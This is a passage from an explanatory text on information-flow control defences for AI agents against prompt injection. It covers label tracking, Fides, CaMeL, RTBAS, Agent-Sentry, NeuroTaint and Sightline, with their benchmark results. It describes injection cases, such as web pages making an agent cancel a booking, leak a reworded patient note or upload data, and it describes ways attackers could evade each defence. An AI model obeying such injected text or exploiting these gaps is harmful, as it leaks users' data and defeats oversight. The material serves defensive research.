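Re-running an agent shows whether an action depended on a suspect input, but the overseer has to do the extra runs and interpret the differences. The overseer can instead label everything the agent reads, pass the labels on to whatever the agent produces, and check them before each action. This is called *information-flow control*, and computer scientists developed it for ordinary programs long before language models existed.

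Dorothy Denning set out the standard form of information-flow control in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a label, and when a program combines two pieces, the result gets the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label records who could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

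Information can pass through a program in two ways. If the program sets a message equal to a bank balance, it copies the value. This is an *explicit flow*. If it sets the message to "yes" when the balance is above £1,000 and to "no" otherwise, the message reveals whether the balance is above £1,000, even though the program hasn't copied it. This is an *implicit flow*, because the value decides which branch the program takes. A complete tracker gives the message the balance's label in both cases.

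### How far this matches content and routing

An explicit flow carries content, but some implicit flows look like routing because a value can determine where a program reads next. When a program looks up entry number i in a table, i acts as an address and the entry is the content. The cached line a = b + 1 acted much like i in Llama, where it mostly determined which variable the model read. A label tracker attaches the labels of both i and the entry to the result of a look-up.

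The match fails when a value decides what an agent does rather than where it reads. Suppose an agent phones a customer only if the customer's email contains the word "urgent". The email's content then determines whether the agent calls, which is an implicit flow. But the agent reads the email whether or not it contains the word, so a record of where it reads would look the same in both cases.

A tracker can find a program's branches in its code. A language model has no such list of branches, so the tracker has to either assume that anything in the context could have affected the output or estimate which parts did.

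### Why the labels spread

The safe assumption is that every output inherits the labels of everything in the context. Suppose an agent is paying the plumber's invoice, and the overseer sets two rules. The agent may make a payment only if everything it has read is trusted, and it may send a message only to people who may read everything it has read. The agent reads three messages in this order:

| Message | Its own label | Label of the whole context | May pay? | May email the plumber? |
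|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read | Yes | Yes |
| Bank balance | Trusted, user only | Trusted, user only | Yes | No |
| Plumber's invoice | Untrusted, user and plumber | Untrusted, user only | No | No |

By the third message, the agent can no longer do what the user asked. It can't even tell the plumber that the invoice has arrived, although that message wouldn't use the bank balance. The context's label never becomes less restrictive, so one web page can limit the agent for the rest of the task. Security researchers call this *label creep*.

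### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues built an agent called Fides that avoids much of this over-labelling by hiding restricted text from its main model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool. In the plumber's case, it could request a payment of "the amount in invoice 1" without reading the invoice. The decision to pay would still be trusted, although the amount would not. A developer can allow this while requiring that the recipient come from a trusted source.

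If the text needs processing, Fides gives it to a second model that has no tools and stores the answer in another variable. Sometimes the main model has to know something about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, before it can choose the next step. Fides can then restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

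Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without the yes-or-no restriction. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

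Fides recovered part of the loss except on travel tasks, where many tools could run even after the model had read untrusted text and the model had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1 instead of GPT-4o, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides when both ran without checks, and none against either with checks. AgentDojo scored three attacks against Fides as successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. However, they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator can't know which fields future attacks will use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an attacker's text through.

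They also proved *explicit secrecy*, which guarantees that, for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing secret data cannot change anything public. The proof takes the labels as given, but it needs no estimate of what the model used, because the tracker assumes the model used everything it saw.

The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes. If the agent contacts the plumber only when the balance is high, the contact reveals something about the balance. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. An attacker can still corrupt the content of a permitted action. For example, an email could cause the second model to return an empty summary, which Fides would then send.

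### Writing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't send instructions back to the planner. The plan therefore sets out which sources the agent will consult before the agent has read any of them.

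This doesn't stop a fraudster from changing the account number on the invoice, because that would change a value without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them at every tool call. A rule that account numbers must come from the user's saved contacts would block the payment.

The weakness of this approach is that the planner has to anticipate what the agent will find. Costa and colleagues judged that in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, the correct sequence of tool calls depends on the data. A plan can include branches for foreseen cases, but a request such as "do what is on my to-do list" may require steps that the planner can't foresee.

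Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Sentry* that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks in AgentDojo and a related benchmark, but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run. They were comparing it with their own system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Separating the plan from the data doesn't by itself rule out implicit flows either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions, that make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, if a certain secret value makes the program fail, anyone who sees it fail learns something about the secret.

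### Estimating which messages mattered

*RTBAS*, by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), lets the model read the history but tries to pass on only the relevant labels. Before each tool call, a *screener* estimates which parts of the history the call depends on. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts, hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one, and has the model generate the call from what remains. If the call breaks a rule, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

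Suppose the agent is about to email the plumber that the invoice has arrived. The screener should select the request and the invoice, whose combined label allows the plumber to read the message. RTBAS then hides the bank balance, and the agent can send the email. The payment would still need the user's confirmation because it depends on the untrusted invoice.

The hiding step makes the screener's mistakes much less dangerous. If the screener overlooks the bank balance when the message needs it, the model has to write the message without it, so the task may fail but the balance stays secret. Zhong and colleagues conclude that screener errors can't compromise security. That holds for hidden data the model would have copied, but the screener has read the whole history, so hidden text can still influence which other parts the model sees. This is an implicit flow, though probably a narrow one.

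RTBAS tests two screeners. One is a language model that judges which parts of the context are relevant. The other is a small classifier that uses attention weights multiplied by gradients. These come from a small open model, so the classifier can work with GPT-4o, whose internals are not available. On AgentDojo, both screeners stopped every attack that broke the security rules. In one other case, a possible injection appeared in text labelled as trusted, so RTBAS did not track it.

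The judge lowered task completion by less than 1% during attacks and by 10% without them. The attention screener lowered it by 3% during attacks and by 7.4% without them. These figures count every call that needed confirmation as refused, so a real user could recover some of the loss. Completion was much lower on Slack tasks, at 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener, because those tasks often require acting on untrusted web pages. The attention screener's results may also somewhat overstate its performance, since the researchers trained it on 40 cases from AgentDojo itself.

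Another test used 37 cases in which an agent had access to private data. Asking for confirmation every time produced unnecessary requests in 30% of cases. The judge reduced this to 8% and the attention screener to 16%. But in 11% of cases, each screener hid private data that the task needed instead of asking the user. Screening also lengthened the average run on banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge.

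### Asking the agent where its values came from

Agent-Sentry records a source for each argument of a tool call. It adds fields to the tools, and the agent's own model must fill these in with each value's origin and whether the model copied, derived or generated it. The system removes these fields before the tool runs. It then compares the pattern of sources and earlier calls with patterns from previous runs, checks uncertain cases against a list of known values, and sends any that are still uncertain to a judge model.

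Knowing a value's source can help to distinguish a user's request from an attacker's when a list of approved values cannot. In one set of office tasks, the user sometimes asks the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com, and in others an attacker plants an instruction to write to the same address. An allowlist has to accept both emails or neither.

Sequeira and colleagues highlight that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of ordinary runs. They obtained these figures by fitting the rules on the same runs that they used for testing. Other tests on those benchmarks are more informative:

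| How they fitted Agent-Sentry | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, same runs as the test | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rules, the researchers' own larger dataset | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Trained classifier, mostly other runs from the same benchmarks | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained classifier, the researchers' own larger dataset | 90.9% | 64.4% |

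The system blocks a fairly stable share of attacks, but it interferes with many more ordinary runs when their patterns are unfamiliar. There were only 126 ordinary runs, so the percentages for them are imprecise.

The source records come from the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Agent-Sentry can check whether a value recorded as copied appears in the stated source, but this is harder for a value that the model has reworded or calculated. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce, but do not remove, the dependence on the model's reports.

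They also argue that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, but an implicit flow can break this rule. Suppose a user asks about a booking, and a malicious web page tells the agent to cancel it. The booking number comes from the user, so every argument has a trusted source even though the web page caused the cancellation. Checking the sources of the arguments would miss this attack, though the unusual sequence of calls might still raise an alarm.

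### Influence without a copied value

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the run for influence that text matching can miss. In one example, a web page tells an agent to include a confidential patient note in a report but to reword it. The report then contains the patient's diagnosis and treatment without any sentence from the note. In another example, a search result says that the agent must upload its findings before running any code. The agent changes which tool it calls, and the data it uploads doesn't have to contain any words from the search result.

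NeuroTaint adds a unique code to each tool result and checks whether the code appears in a later action. It also looks for shared text and similar meaning, and compares smaller pieces of long documents. If these checks find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral. This resembles re-running the agent without the source, but the model only predicts the result. NeuroTaint also saves the source records with the agent's memory, so it can connect a stored document with a report written days later.

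Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 of their own scenarios, half of them designed so that an untrusted source would influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. It found 37 of the 40 cases in which the source affected only the choice of action. In most of the cases it missed, the agent had reworded the content.

They compared it with a version of Fides that found 108 influences and raised 106 false alarms. This is weak evidence about the Fides that Costa and colleagues built. A tracker that labels every output with everything in the context should miss no influence within a session, and Fides would treat the changed tool call as untrusted once its main model had read the search result. The version in the test raised no alarms on four of the twenty agent frameworks, which suggests it was set up incorrectly.

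The scenario labels are also imperfect because they describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in the run. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, probably in part because the agent resisted some of the attacks, so there was no influence to detect. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole provenance chain and few systems that report protecting their logs against tampering, so an audit like this may rely on altered logs.

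### What attention can prove about influence

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, worked out what the attention weights from a single model call can prove about which inputs affected its output. Their starting point is easy to see in the example with three sources. For a source with weight a and value v, in a head with output o,

effect of a small change in the value = a × change

effect of a small change in the score = a × (v − o) × change

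Source A has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 10, and the output is 6. Raising A's value by 0.01 raises the output by 0.007, and raising A's score by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.028. Both effects have A's weight as a factor, so both vanish when the weight is zero. Xu and colleagues extend this argument through all the layers and prove that an input can't affect the output, to first order, unless a chain of attention connects them. They also checked the proof by computer.

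"To first order" means that the proof covers only very small changes to the input, and a larger change can have a quite different effect. Suppose a head reads from an input with value u and score 20u, and from an attention sink with score 0. The head gives the input only about two billionths of its attention when u is −1 but nearly all of it when u is 1, and the answer can change. The input therefore determines the answer even in the run where the head hardly reads it. Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that a program didn't take.

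They also prove that an attention head can read an input heavily without using it, which fits the earlier evidence that attention weights are an unreliable measure of influence. Tracking what is read can also miss influence in models that combine attention with a running state, as some versions of Mamba do. In these models, an input can affect the output by making the model forget earlier text, even if nothing reads from that input.

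Attention weights alone therefore can't prove that it is safe to drop a label. Sightline instead trains a classifier on the weights from every head, using examples where three language models had judged whether the output used each input. It then sets a threshold that limits how often the classifier misses a real influence. With n known influences, each from a separate group of software projects, and an acceptable miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

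k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 999 known influences and a limit of 1%, k is 10, so a new influence has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest score. This guarantee is also proved, but it applies only on average and only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Misses can still cluster, as in one test where the overall miss rate was 5% but Sightline missed 10.1% of the influences on the answers the model was most confident about.

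Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on four models, with prompts from 2,103 groups of related software projects. At the 1% limit, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 22% to 38% for the best other method on each model. However, only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unused, so half of the unnecessary labels is about one label in fifteen.

Sightline also works when the same content appears twice, as when an invoice and a reminder email both give the amount due. With two extra copies of an input in the prompt, its AUROC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for a method that removes one copy at a time. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. For a closed model, an open model can process the same prompt and answer instead.

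Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test on 120 tool calls by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, with a 5% limit. A rule against risky actions with untrusted labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 such calls, the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%. An attacker who knows about Sightline could also search for text that the classifier overlooks. Such attacks would not resemble the cases used to set the threshold, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

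An operator could limit the damage from such a miss by combining Sightline with the hiding step from RTBAS. In Sightline's own test, a miss removes a label from a call that the injected text has already influenced, so the call may go through. If the operator instead hid every input that Sightline considered unused and generated the call again, overlooked text could no longer directly influence the new call, and a miss would usually result in a failed task. Xu and colleagues did not test this combination, which would require a second model call for each action.
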